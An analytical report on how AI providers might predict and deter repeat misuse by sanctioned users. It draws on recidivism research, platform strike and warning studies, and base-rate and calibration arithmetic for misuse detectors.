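Most of the information that helps predict reoffending comes from a few facts, mainly age and criminal record. Older people reoffend less, and people with long records reoffend more. Longer questionnaires also ask about things like unemployment or friends in trouble with the law, but much of this probably overlaps with age and record. *Predicting general criminal recidivism in mentally disordered offenders*, a study of offenders in Basel, found that past convictions and age were the strongest predictors, followed by the type of offence, the variety of past crimes and substance abuse. No other clinical information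 contributed significantly. Instruments that rely on the same facts give similar results. In a meta-analysis cited by Dressel and Farid, Yang, Wong and Coid judged nine instruments for predicting violence "essentially interchangeable".

Another reason is that much of what leads to a crime has not happened when the prediction is made. A parolee may find a job or lose one, move away from old friends or run into them. These events limit how well even a perfect instrument can predict. Suppose that in a group of 200 people, half each have a 20 per cent chance of reoffending and half a 50 per cent chance, and that an instrument identifies everyone's chance exactly. About 70 people will reoffend, about 50 of them from the riskier half, and the instrument's AUC will be only about 0.66. An AUC of 0.70 may therefore mean that an instrument has missed useful information, or that little more could have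 been known when the prediction was made.

Reoffending is also hard to measure. Most studies count arrests or returns to prison, which depend on the police and the courts as well as on the offender. Some people commit crimes and are never caught, while others go back to prison without a new crime. Even an instrument that predicted crime perfectly would seem to make errors when judged by these records.

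Prediction has proved just as difficult outside criminal justice. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a study that had followed thousands of American children, most of them from birth, and their families. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to the child's ninth birthday, along with the age-15 outcomes for some of those families. The teams had to predict six age-15 outcomes for the rest, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

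The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula using three facts about the mother and an earlier measure of the outcome did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. They tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those in which something unusual had happened.

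Salganik and colleagues warned that predictability may differ in other settings, and none of the outcomes in their contest was a crime. Still, 160 teams made weak predictions from rich data, and it is unlikely that they all overlooked a much better method. The researchers advised policymakers to check whether a complex model beats a simple one before paying for it.

### What carries over to AI accounts

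Criminologists have found that age and criminal record are the most useful facts for predicting reoffending, but AI providers have less reliable information about both than courts do. A court knows who the defendant is and usually has a reliable age and criminal record. An AI provider may have only an email address, a payment card and an age that the user typed in. Its record of past violations belongs to the account, so a user who opens a new account starts with a clean record unless the provider links the two.

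A provider has much better evidence of conduct than a court does. A court sees a few recorded offences spread over years, while a provider may have thousands of messages from the past month. Nath and colleagues' notes suggest that such records are useful, and a study of internet forums is even closer to the provider's problem.

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015), in *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, tried to predict which users moderators would later ban from the comment sections of CNN, the political site Breitbart and the gaming site IGN. Using 18 months of data on 1.7 million users, they paired each banned user with a similarly active user who was never banned, and gave a classifier each user's first ten posts. The classifier's average AUC was 0.82 with ten posts and 0.80 with five.

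Those figures are better than most recidivism instruments achieve, but the posts themselves contributed little. On CNN, features of the text such as readability and swearing had an AUC of only 0.62. Other users' reactions, such as votes and reports, and the record of which posts moderators had deleted each reached 0.75 alone. An AI provider's own flags and warnings are equivalent to the deletions, but it mostly lacks the reactions because nobody else sees a private conversation. However, its software can analyze text far better than the word counts used in 2015, so 0.62 is probably too low an estimate for a provider today.

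The classifier also found obvious offenders far more easily than discreet ones. It identified 99 per cent of banned users who had more than half of their posts deleted, but 41 per cent of those with fewer deletions. A careful misuser of an AI system, who spreads requests out and triggers few flags, resembles the second group.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that one in five of the users their classifier flagged had been wrongly identified. Their data also included equal numbers of banned and unbanned users, which made the task easier. Their published figures imply that the classifier caught about 64 per cent of the banned users and wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the rest. On CNN, moderators banned only about 3 per cent of all users. At the same error rates, only about one in eight flagged users there would later be banned.

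The study predicted moderators' decisions, which are an imperfect measure of misconduct. Moderators grew less tolerant of the users they eventually banned, and deleted those users' later posts more often than earlier ones of similar quality. A classifier trained on such decisions also learns the moderators' biases. An AI company that trains a risk score on its own past bans would have the same problem. The researchers also excluded anyone banned more than once, so they measured who was banned rather than who reoffended after a sanction.

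A score built in one place may not work in another. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites research on defendants in Florida and Kentucky in which recidivism models did not work well across jurisdictions and needed retraining on local data. The forum classifiers worked better on sites they had not been trained on, with an average AUC of 0.74, but they still lost accuracy. A provider would need to test its score on its own users, and test it again whenever a new model changes what those users can do.

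A provider can probably predict misuse on its own service over the next few weeks better than a parole board can predict reoffending, because it can see recent conduct and less can happen in a few weeks than in four years. Cheng and colleagues found that posts written shortly before a ban predicted it better than older ones. The provider has no such advantage in predicting offline violence, which it cannot see, and its software is unlikely to do much better there than instruments that use the person's age, record and circumstances.

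The experiments on human judgement also apply to the staff who review flagged accounts. They judge rare events from long, distracting records and seldom learn what a user went on to do. Lin and colleagues' volunteers greatly overestimated the risk under similar conditions. A provider could reduce the error by having reviewers write down, for each account they leave open, the probability that the user will break the rules again, and later showing them which users did.

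A provider could use the same records to run a test like Burgess's. It could score each account when issuing it a warning, wait six months and count the new violations. It could then check whether the score predicted these violations better than a count of earlier violations, the closest thing it has to a criminal record.

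## How often do sanctioned users offend again, and do sanctions change that?

A provider that scores the accounts it has warned also needs to know what share of them break the rules again, because that base rate strongly affects how many of its predictions will be right. AI companies do not appear to publish this figure, but governments publish the equivalent for released prisoners, and a few social platforms publish it for users they have penalised. The published rates range from 6 to 82 per cent, partly because the groups are very different and partly because the publishers count reoffending differently.

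### Released prisoners

Durose, Cooper and Snyder, statisticians at the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, tracked 404,638 people released from state prisons in 30 states in 2005. Police arrested 67.8 per cent of them again within three years and 76.6 per cent within five. In the 23 states with records of returns to prison, 49.7 per cent were back within three years and 55.1 per cent within five.

Measuring return to prison instead of rearrest therefore lowers the three-year figure by about 18 points, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of states. Researchers also use reconviction, which counts only offences that end in a conviction and so misses cases that prosecutors drop.

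The follow-up period matters as much. The Bureau of Justice Statistics tracked prisoners released in 24 states in 2008 and found that police had arrested about 66 per cent of them within three years and 82 per cent within ten. This cumulative share cannot fall, but the share arrested in a single year dropped from 43 per cent in the first year to 22 per cent in the tenth. Only 16 per cent had their first new arrest after the third year, so most of those arrested in the tenth year had almost certainly already been arrested since their release.

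Reoffending rates hardly change across release years when the definition and follow-up period stay the same. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Reentry Trends in the U.S.*, 67.5 per cent of prisoners released in 15 states in 1994 were rearrested within three years, which is within two points of the figures for prisoners released in 2005 and 2008.

### Strikes and warnings on platforms

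Platforms report far lower rates of repeat offending. In August 2023, Microsoft's gaming service Xbox introduced a system of up to eight strikes per player (Xbox, 2023). Each strike stays on record for six months and suspends the player from the service's social features. The following May, Xbox (2024) announced that 88 per cent of players who had received a strike had not received another penalty since the launch. Among players punished after someone reported their voice chat, the figure was 98 per cent.

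Xbox concluded that most players choose to improve after one suspension, even a short one. But no player in the count had more than nine months to offend again, and some probably had only weeks. Xbox did not say how many of the 88 per cent were still playing. The 98 per cent also depends on reports from other players, so someone who shouts abuse again but is not reported counts as improved. When Xbox (2026) announced its latest report, which covers 2025, it highlighted a 90 per cent fall in complaints about spam messages and gave no new figure for repeat offenders.

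Bickert (2023), then vice-president of content policy at Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that nearly 80 per cent of users with a low number of strikes do not break the rules again in the next 60 days. Bickert gave this as a reason to punish less quickly. Meta now typically restricts accounts from the seventh violation, after several warnings and explanations, but still acts immediately on the most serious content.

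Since then Meta has also let first offenders erase a strike by completing a short educational exercise. Over 2.1 million Facebook users did so between January and April 2025, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025). Meta did not report how many of them broke a rule afterwards, so these figures don't show whether the exercise reduces repeat offences. When Meta asked users why they had broken the rule, nearly half of those who answered on Facebook said they had not known it, and more than 35 per cent said Meta had misunderstood their post.

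YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported in 2019 that 94 per cent of users who receive a first strike never get a second. Four years later, its *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reported that "more than 80%" of warned creators never break its policies again. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that repeat offending rose, because it counts any further violation instead of a second strike, and it starts from a warning that YouTube had since added before the first strike. Neither announcement gives a follow-up period, so both figures may include people who reoffended after the count. A creator warned the day before the count, for example, would probably have been recorded as not reoffending.

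### Blocked editors on Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes its record of blocks, so outsiders can check what happens after a sanction. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) studied 6,026 editors of the English-language site whom moderators had temporarily blocked for the first time. The reasons were personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing, or "edit warring" (repeatedly undoing each other's changes). The sample included only editors who had been active for at least a month and had written at least eight comments, which excluded most accounts created purely for vandalism. The median block lasted one day.

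The paper gives two different figures for reoffending within six months, 18 per cent in its introduction and 38.5 per cent in its results. The higher figure fits the paper's other numbers better. Moderators eventually blocked 52.3 per cent of the editors again, and half of those second blocks came within 32 days. So about 26 per cent of all the editors were blocked again within 32 days, which is more than the 18 per cent given for six months.

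Thirty per cent of the editors stopped taking part in discussions within six months of the block, a third of them while it was still in force. An editor who leaves cannot get a second block, so some of the 47.7 per cent with a clean record afterwards had left. The same must be true of some of Xbox's 88 per cent.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that 30 per cent of editors blocked for more than a day left within a month, compared with 24 per cent of those with shorter blocks. Among those who stayed, they found no statistically significant difference in reoffending between the two groups.

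They then tried to measure whether editors thought the block was fair, using the messages blocked editors wrote to moderators. Editors who apologised reoffended less often, and those who challenged the moderators with direct questions reoffended somewhat more often. Editors who used words such as "unjust" or "unfounded" also seemed more likely to reoffend, but that result was borderline and did not hold after the researchers matched editors by activity and time on the site.

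The biggest difference was among editors whose blocks moderators shortened after an appeal. They were much less likely to reoffend, even though the median reduction was only 22 hours. The researchers suspect that a successful appeal persuades people that the system is fair. However, moderators usually grant appeals to people who admit fault and argue convincingly that it will not happen again, so they may have picked out people who would have behaved anyway. The researchers acknowledge that their findings show correlation, not causation.

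Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also tried to predict which blocked editors would reoffend within six months, using a sample in which half did. A classifier that used each editor's activity and time on the site was right 60.6 per cent of the time. One that used only the reason for the block was right 52.9 per cent of the time, and one that used only the block's length did no better than guessing. More active editors were less likely to leave and more likely to reoffend. An AI provider might see the same pattern, since its heaviest users have the most reason to stay and the most chances to break a rule.

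### Why the published rates mislead

All these rates count only detected offences. Suppose an AI provider warns 1,000 users and 300 of them each break the rules one more time. If its software catches 60 per cent of violations, the provider records 180 repeat offenders, a rate of 18 per cent. If it then installs software that catches 90 per cent, the recorded rate for an identical group rises to 27 per cent. An outsider comparing the two figures could wrongly conclude that warnings had become less effective.

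The reoffending rate also depends on whom the provider bans outright. Suppose 1,000 users break the rules, and the provider bans the worst 100 and warns the other 900, of whom 180 offend again. The reoffending rate among warned users is 20 per cent. If the provider instead warns all 1,000, and 60 of the worst 100 also offend again, the rate is 24 per cent, though the other 900 behaved the same. A banned account cannot offend, so a provider that banned everybody would record no repeat offences, even if many of those users came back under other names.

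Monitoring sanctioned accounts more closely exaggerates their users' risk of breaking the rules compared with other users. Suppose that 10 per cent of warned users and 10 per cent of all other users break the rules in a given month. If the provider detects 60 per cent of violations on warned accounts and 30 per cent elsewhere, it will record violations by 6 per cent of warned users and 3 per cent of the rest, and may conclude that a past warning doubles the risk.

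Wrongful warnings distort the measured reoffending rate in both directions. An innocent user flagged by chance will probably not be flagged again and will look like a reformed offender, which lowers the rate. The rate rises when a crime novelist's work keeps triggering the same classifier, because the novelist is counted as a repeat offender.

An AI provider could avoid most of these problems by publishing a single table. It would follow every warned user for the same time, say 180 days, and report each kind of violation separately. It would state whether a repeat violation means an automated flag or one that a reviewer confirmed, and would include violations on other accounts it had linked to the same person. It would divide the users without a repeat violation into those who kept using the service, those who left, and those it later banned for another reason. It would also have to disclose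 any changes to its detectors during the period and whether it monitored warned accounts more closely. A rate per thousand messages would also help account for heavy use.

### Deterrence, incapacitation and stopping anyway

Even that table would not show whether the warnings had done any good. Suppose 80 of 100 sanctioned users never break the rules again. Fear of a worse sanction may have deterred some. A warning may have taught others a rule they didn't know. Some may have wanted to continue but lost their accounts, which is incapacitation. The rest would have stopped anyway, because they had satisfied their curiosity or finished the story they were writing.

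Only deterrence and teaching change what a person chooses to do, and prison seems to be poor at both. Drawing on the work of the criminologist Daniel Nagin, the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice accepts that prison keeps offenders off the street but considers prison sentences unlikely to deter future crime. A ban from an AI service incapacitates a person much less completely than prison does, because a banned user can open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge user did, or go to another company.

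Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reviewed research on police, imprisonment and the death penalty. Studies consistently found that increasing police presence, or using it better, deters crime. Lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. In a separate chapter with the same main title, Nagin refined the usual claim that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment, arguing that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of what follows. The speed of punishment may also matter. A literature review by the research company NSI (2024) ranks it below certainty and above severity.

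Hawaii's HOPE trial applied these ideas by giving people on probation swift and certain but mild sanctions. An attempt to replicate it at several other sites failed. Certainty may matter as much as Nagin thinks, but it may still be hard to turn into a programme that works in more than one place.

AI providers are unusually well placed to make detection certain because their software can scan almost every message, whereas police never learn of many crimes. But people respond to the risk they perceive, and a user who has never received a warning may not know that messages are scanned.

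### Experiments on social platforms

The best evidence on whether sanctions change users' behaviour comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million comments by American adults. Cheng worked at Meta, so the researchers had access to data that outsiders rarely see.

Facebook's software scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, it hid the comment without telling the author, and other people could see it only if they changed a setting. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and sent the author a warning. Comments just below and just above the higher threshold are almost the same, and so, on average, are the people who wrote them. If the two groups later behave very differently, the sanction is the likely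 cause. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

The threshold was not strict, because Facebook also deleted some comments below it, for instance after users reported them, and spared some above it. The researchers corrected for this with a ratio:

effect of deletion = (jump in later violations at the threshold) ÷ (jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold)

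Suppose authors just above the threshold have an average of 0.06 fewer later violations than those just below it, and crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points. Each deletion then prevents an average of 0.12 violations.

In the week after a deletion and warning, people with no recent violations had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than they otherwise would have. People just below the threshold for deletion had 0.23 on average, so the deletion and warning cut repeat violations roughly in half. The reduction lasted, and was 0.19 after four weeks. The warned users also wrote 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, compared with an average of 13 among people just below the threshold. By the fourth week, any remaining drop in commenting was too small to distinguish from chance, so they had apparently returned to commenting while breaking fewer rules.

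An average of 0.23 also means that at least 77 per cent of the users just below the threshold did not have another comment hidden or deleted that week, although Facebook had usually only hidden their earlier comments, without telling them. A week is much shorter than the 60 days in Bickert's figure, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a platform can report that about four in five sanctioned users behaved well afterwards even if most of them would have done so without the sanction. Xbox and YouTube had no comparison group, so their figures don't show how much good the strikes did.

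People with one recent violation were also barred from posting for 24 hours. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues excluded those 24 hours from the count, so any improvement they found was not due to people being unable to post. Over four weeks, this group had 0.28 fewer violations per person, compared with 0.19 fewer for first offenders. The margins of error overlap widely and the groups contain different people, so the study cannot show whether the suspension added anything to the deletion and warning.

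Hiding a comment without telling its author had no detectable effect on that person's later behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports a compatible result from two randomised trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In one trial, the filter cut users' views of offensive comments by 12 per cent. In the other, which scored posts as soon as people wrote them, it cut views of offensive posts by 95 per cent. Users did not visit more, post more or write fewer offensive things in either trial. These results count against the idea that people behave badly because they see others do it. They are only indirect evidence about sanctions, because the trials changed what people saw and did not penalise anyone for what they had written.

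In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested whether warnings alone reduce hateful language. In 2020 they picked 4,327 Twitter users who regularly used hateful language and followed someone whom Twitter had just suspended. They sent most of these users a public tweet warning that they could be suspended too, and sent nothing to a randomly chosen control group. About 7 per cent of the users' tweets had been hateful. The warnings lowered that share by 0.7 percentage points, or about a tenth, in the following week.

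The warnings' effect had disappeared a month later, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). More polite messages that acknowledged the user's right to free expression produced a drop of 15 to 20 per cent, although the researchers did not find strong evidence that any version worked better than the others. The researchers sent the warnings from accounts they had set up, which had about 100 followers. An official message from Twitter might well have had a stronger and longer-lasting effect, as Facebook's did.

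Explanations help more with some violations than others. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of how users behave after moderators remove their content, found that reasoned explanations reduced resistance when the rule was clear and easy to follow, such as a formatting rule. People who had posted harmful or illegal content tended to resist more when they received longer, more elaborate messages. For the most serious violations, messages could get people to stop taking part but could not easily get them to return and follow the rules.

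### What carries over to AI services

Some of the benefits of sanctions found on social platforms depend on an audience, so they will not carry over to private conversations with an AI model. In Facebook threads with 20 or fewer comments, for example, deleting one comment also led other people in the thread to break the rules less. Users' motives also differ, since people write hateful comments for others to read, while someone who asks a chatbot for phishing emails wants only the emails.

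The benefit of telling users that they have broken a rule probably carries over to AI services. Facebook's deletions, which came with a warning, reduced later rule-breaking, but silently hiding content did not. The study cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion, but a sanction is unlikely to deter users who do not notice it. OpenAI's stricter refusals for some higher-risk accounts may prevent harm by withholding answers, but users who don't know why the model has become less helpful have no reason to behave differently.

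Warnings should work best on people who did not know the rule, and there may be many of them. Nearly half of Meta's respondents said they had not known it, although people who have just broken a rule have an obvious motive to say so. An AI provider could also warn users before they break a rule. Grüning and Katsaros cite a large randomised trial on Twitter in which a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply made people less likely to send it and less likely to write offensive tweets later. A model could state the relevant rule the first time a user comes close to breaking it, which would make the response swift and certain.

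Deliberate offenders are a harder case, and Bickert conceded that some people are determined to break the rules whatever the company does. A fraudster warned by an AI company can disguise the next request or switch to a rival. Either way, the company will see fewer violations, just as it would if the fraudster had reformed. Facebook's users could disguise their comments too, but a threat has no effect if nobody recognises it, and leaving was harder because their friends were all on Facebook. A disguised request to a chatbot still works if it gets an answer. A measured fall in violations after a warning is therefore likely to overstate the real fall in misuse by more on an AI service than on a social platform.

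The evidence gives little support for long suspensions as a deterrent. Nagin found that making punishment more severe adds little deterrence, and Wikipedia's longer blocks drove away more editors without reducing reoffending. Long suspensions also leave the provider with less information. Bickert wrote that Facebook's 30-day blocks made it harder to spot patterns of violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site for longer. A long suspension or a ban can still keep someone away from the service, but the value of that depends on what else the person can use. Shutting a hacker out of the only model that can write a working exploit may prevent an attack, while shutting out someone who wants insulting poems prevents almost nothing, because any chatbot can write them.

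AI providers could measure the effect of their own warnings with the method Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used, without withholding a warning from anyone who would normally get one. Providers already act when an account reaches a set threshold, so they could compare accounts that just reached it with accounts that just missed it, and count confirmed violations in both groups over the next six months. Reviewers would have to watch both groups equally closely, without knowing which accounts had received a warning. The method would not work for permanent bans, since a banned account has no later behaviour to compare. It would also measure the effect only on users near the threshold, who are rarely the most dangerous.

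## What does a risk score say about one account?

A detector's error rates apply to groups, such as all the innocent users of a service. A reviewer looking at one flagged account wants to know how likely that user is to be misusing the service, which depends on both the error rates and how common misuse is.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a provider has N accounts and a share b of them, the base rate, belong to misusers. A detector with sensitivity s flags s × b × N misusers. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags f × (1 − b) × N innocent users. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the detector's precision, and N cancels out:

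precision = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the theorem for working out how far a piece of evidence should change a probability.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 belong to misusers. Its detector flags 90 per cent of the misusers' accounts and 1 per cent of all the others. That makes 4,500 misusers' accounts and 9,950 innocent ones, so the detector's precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers, is 31 per cent.

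The rule is easier to use with odds. Before any flag, the odds that an account belongs to a misuser are 5,000 to 995,000, or 1 to 199. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, s ÷ f, which is 90 here, so they become 90 to 199. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, whatever the base rate.

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI companies did. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They complained that publications "virtually never reported" base rates, which usually made it impossible to tell whether a test was useful. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that colleagues tended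 to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its precision.

The detector in the example fails Meehl and Rosen's test. A provider that left every account alone would be right about 99.5 per cent of them. One that treated every flagged user as a misuser would misjudge 9,950 innocent people and miss 500 misusers, so it would be right about only 98.96 per cent. Acting on flags corrects a mistake for each true flag but adds one for each false flag, so it improves accuracy only if more than half of the flags are correct. But this test counts all mistakes equally, and missing a misuser may do far more harm than wrongly warning an innocent user.

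Tests of detectors often contain far more harmful examples than a real service does, which hides how many flags would be wrong in practice. Mistral Large, one of the general models that Mariaccia and colleagues tested, detected 64.4 per cent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 10.6 per cent of harmless ones. At those rates, 86 per cent of its flags would be correct if half of all prompts were harmful, but only 3 per cent would be if one prompt in 200 were harmful.

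Even with a high AUC, a detector can produce mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers software that spots AI agents an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, well above most recidivism instruments. Its threshold was meant to catch four in five attacks. When attacks made up 2 per cent of cases, its precision was 7.6 per cent, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When they made up 0.1 per cent, precision fell to 0.4 per cent.

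The same detector's precision also depended on the type of harmless cases in the test. At the 2 per cent rate, precision was 11.7 per cent when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when they were all hard. A provider with many security researchers among its customers should therefore expect lower precision than one whose customers mostly ask for recipes, even if misuse is equally common in both groups.

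Small tests can be misleading too. If a detector flags none of 300 innocent accounts, its precision looks perfect, but a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent accounts would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result. With 5,000 misusers in a million accounts, that detector's true precision could be as low as 31 per cent. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, avoids this problem by calculating precision from the lower limit of the filter's sensitivity and the upper limit of its false positive rate.

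Summary scores can also hide how many innocent people a detector flags. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) compares how well models detect employees who pose a threat to their own company. Two models scored 0.80 on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. One had a false positive rate of 2.1 per cent on normal activity and escalated three people, while the other had a rate of 81.3 per cent and escalated 41.

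### What a human reviewer adds

Suppose people review all 14,450 flagged accounts in the example. They confirm 90 per cent of the true flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, which leaves 4,050 misusers and 995 innocent users. Precision rises from 31 to 80 per cent. The review multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a misuser by 9 (90 ÷ 10), just as the flag multiplied them by 90. The reviewers wrongly clear 450 misusers, and the work takes about 2,400 hours at ten minutes an account.

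The provider now passes Meehl and Rosen's test because it classifies 99.8 per cent of accounts correctly. Whether the review is enough still depends on the base rate, as the table shows for the same detector and reviewers.

| Misusers among all accounts | Precision of flags | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 89% |
| 1 in 200 | 31% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 45% |
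| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 7% |

Serious violence is probably much rarer than anything in the table, which is why predicting it needs separate treatment.

The gain from review depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the detector. The 10 per cent figure has to be their error rate on the innocent accounts that the detector flagged, which look more suspicious than typical innocent accounts. Suppose 4,000 of the 9,950 false flags come from crime fiction, security work and the like, and the reviewers misread all of them as the detector did. If they still confirm only 10 per cent of the other 5,950, they wrongly confirm 4,595 innocent users as misusers, and precision after review is 47 per cent instead of 80. If they repeated every one of the detector's mistakes, precision would be 29 per cent, slightly worse than with no review, because they would still clear some real misusers.

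A second opinion can also fail because the reviewer flags too many legitimate cases. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested a conventional machine-learning model and a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the same 3,753 transactions for signs of money laundering. The conventional model wrongly flagged 127 legitimate transactions. The language model also flagged 104 of those, so as a reviewer it would have cleared only 23. It would also have wrongly cleared 59 of the 711 real cases that the conventional model caught. The two models had hardly any special tendency to err on the same cases. They overlapped because the language model flagged about 87 per cent of all legitimate transactions, so its agreement was almost no evidence that a flag was correct.

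AI companies that use a second automated review should measure it in the same way, on accounts the first detector has already flagged. They can make human reviewers' errors more independent of the detector's by showing reviewers the conversation before the reason for the flag. A reviewer who starts with a highlighted sentence about poison is likely to agree with the detector.

### Calibration

Unlike an on-or-off flag, a score can show how strong the evidence is. The provider might give one account a 5 per cent chance of misuse and another 60 per cent. These numbers are useful only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of all accounts scored at 30 per cent do misuse the service.

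A provider can check its scores by grouping accounts with similar scores, waiting, and comparing each group's average score with the share that offended. If 400 accounts have scores close to 30 per cent, the provider should expect about 120 of them to offend, though any number from about 102 to 138 could easily be due to chance. If only 80 offend, the scores are too high. With only 40 accounts, the expected number is 12 and anything from 7 to 17 could easily be due to chance, so the check would detect only large errors.

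*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) reproduces a real table of this kind, in which the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide sorts 618 violent offenders into nine categories. The share who committed further violence rose steadily from 0 per cent in the lowest category to 35 per cent in the fifth and 100 per cent in the highest. But the lowest category had only 11 people and the highest only nine. When Imrey and Dawid fitted a smooth curve to all nine categories, they estimated the risk at between 76 and 89 per cent in the highest category and between 2 and 6 per cent in the lowest.

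A provider should test its risk score on accounts it did not use to build the score. Burgess apparently made the mistake of testing his parole scores on the same cases he built them from.

Most accounts on an AI service will have very low scores, so bands of equal width would not work. A band from 0 to 10 per cent would hold nearly everybody, grouping users who have a 0.1 per cent chance of misuse with others nearly a hundred times as risky. Narrower bands at the bottom need many more accounts because offenders are so rare there. At a score of 0.1 per cent, the provider would need 100,000 accounts to expect 100 offenders.

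Even a calibrated score is useful only if it also ranks misusers above other users. If 0.5 per cent of users are misusers and the provider gives every account a score of 0.5 per cent, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish misusers from other users.

### When the population changes

A score calibrated for one group of users will usually be wrong for a group with a different base rate. In the example, one in 200 users is a misuser, and a flagged account has a 31 per cent chance of misuse. If only one in 2,000 business customers is a misuser, a flag from the same detector still multiplies the odds by 90, but they start at 1 to 1,999. A flagged business account therefore has only a 4.3 per cent chance of misuse. A provider that kept using 31 per cent would overestimate the risk about sevenfold.

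If the signals mean the same thing in both groups, the provider can correct the score without rebuilding it:

new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in the new group ÷ base-rate odds in the old group)

This recalibration multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

The same arithmetic applies to criminal risk tools. In the VRAG table, 31 per cent of all offenders were violent again, compared with 35 per cent of those in the fifth category. If a court used the VRAG in a population where 11 per cent were violent again, and the risk factors worked the same way, only about 13 per cent of the fifth category would be violent again. An expert who quoted 35 per cent would give nearly three times the actual risk.

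Signals often mean different things in different populations, and then one correction is not enough. A classifier trained mostly on English might catch 60 per cent of misusers in another country instead of 90, and wrongly flag 2 per cent of innocent users instead of 1. A flag there would multiply the odds of misuse by 30 instead of 90, so a flagged account would have a 13 per cent chance of misuse even if the base rate were the same as at home. The provider would need labelled examples from that country to measure the difference, just as the recidivism models that transferred badly between Florida and Kentucky needed local data. Imrey and Dawid expect similar trouble when a court applies an instrument to people who are much older, or live in a much more rural area, than those it was built on.

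The provider also has to estimate the new base rate. Reviewing a random sample of the new customers' accounts is more reliable than working backwards from the share of accounts flagged. Misuse is so rare that a small error in the false positive rate can greatly change the result. Among the business customers, the detector would flag 1.0445 per cent of accounts. If the provider knows that the false positive rate is exactly 1 per cent, it can infer that one customer in 2,000 is a misuser. If it believes the rate is 1.04 per cent, it will infer about one in 20,000.

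Base rates also change over time within one group. Imrey and Dawid note that instruments can "age-out" as a society becomes more or less violent, and then need updating. This can happen much faster on an AI service. If warnings work and half the misusers stop, scores from before the change will be too high, and the scoring will look less accurate because the sanctions succeeded.

Users who learn to avoid the detector cause a different error. Suppose misusers disguise their requests so well that the detector catches 45 per cent of them instead of 90. The chance that a flagged account belongs to a misuser then falls from 31 to 18 per cent, while the chance for an unflagged account rises from about 0.05 to 0.28 per cent. Unless the score is updated, it will be too high for flagged accounts and too low for the rest.

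Providers can also make a score less accurate by changing their own systems. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes how Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches, predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame changes to Google's own systems, which had started to suggest flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. An AI company could make the same mistake by releasing a model that gives unrequested details about weapons or drugs, because users would then be flagged for subjects the model had introduced.

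A score that counts past flags treats a flag from March the same as one from September, even if the provider replaced the detector in between. The provider can check whether the flags are comparable by running the old and new detectors on the same accounts for a few weeks before switching.

### Can a group figure apply to one person?

People disagree about whether a provider can apply even a perfectly calibrated score to an individual. Imrey and Dawid wrote their paper to answer the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke, who had argued in 2007 that instruments such as VRAG are too imprecise to use on individuals. In the fifth VRAG category, 35 per cent of people reoffended. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated a 95 per cent margin of error of 27 to 44 per cent for the group and 3 to 91 per cent for one person in it, and concluded that the individual results were "virtually meaningless".

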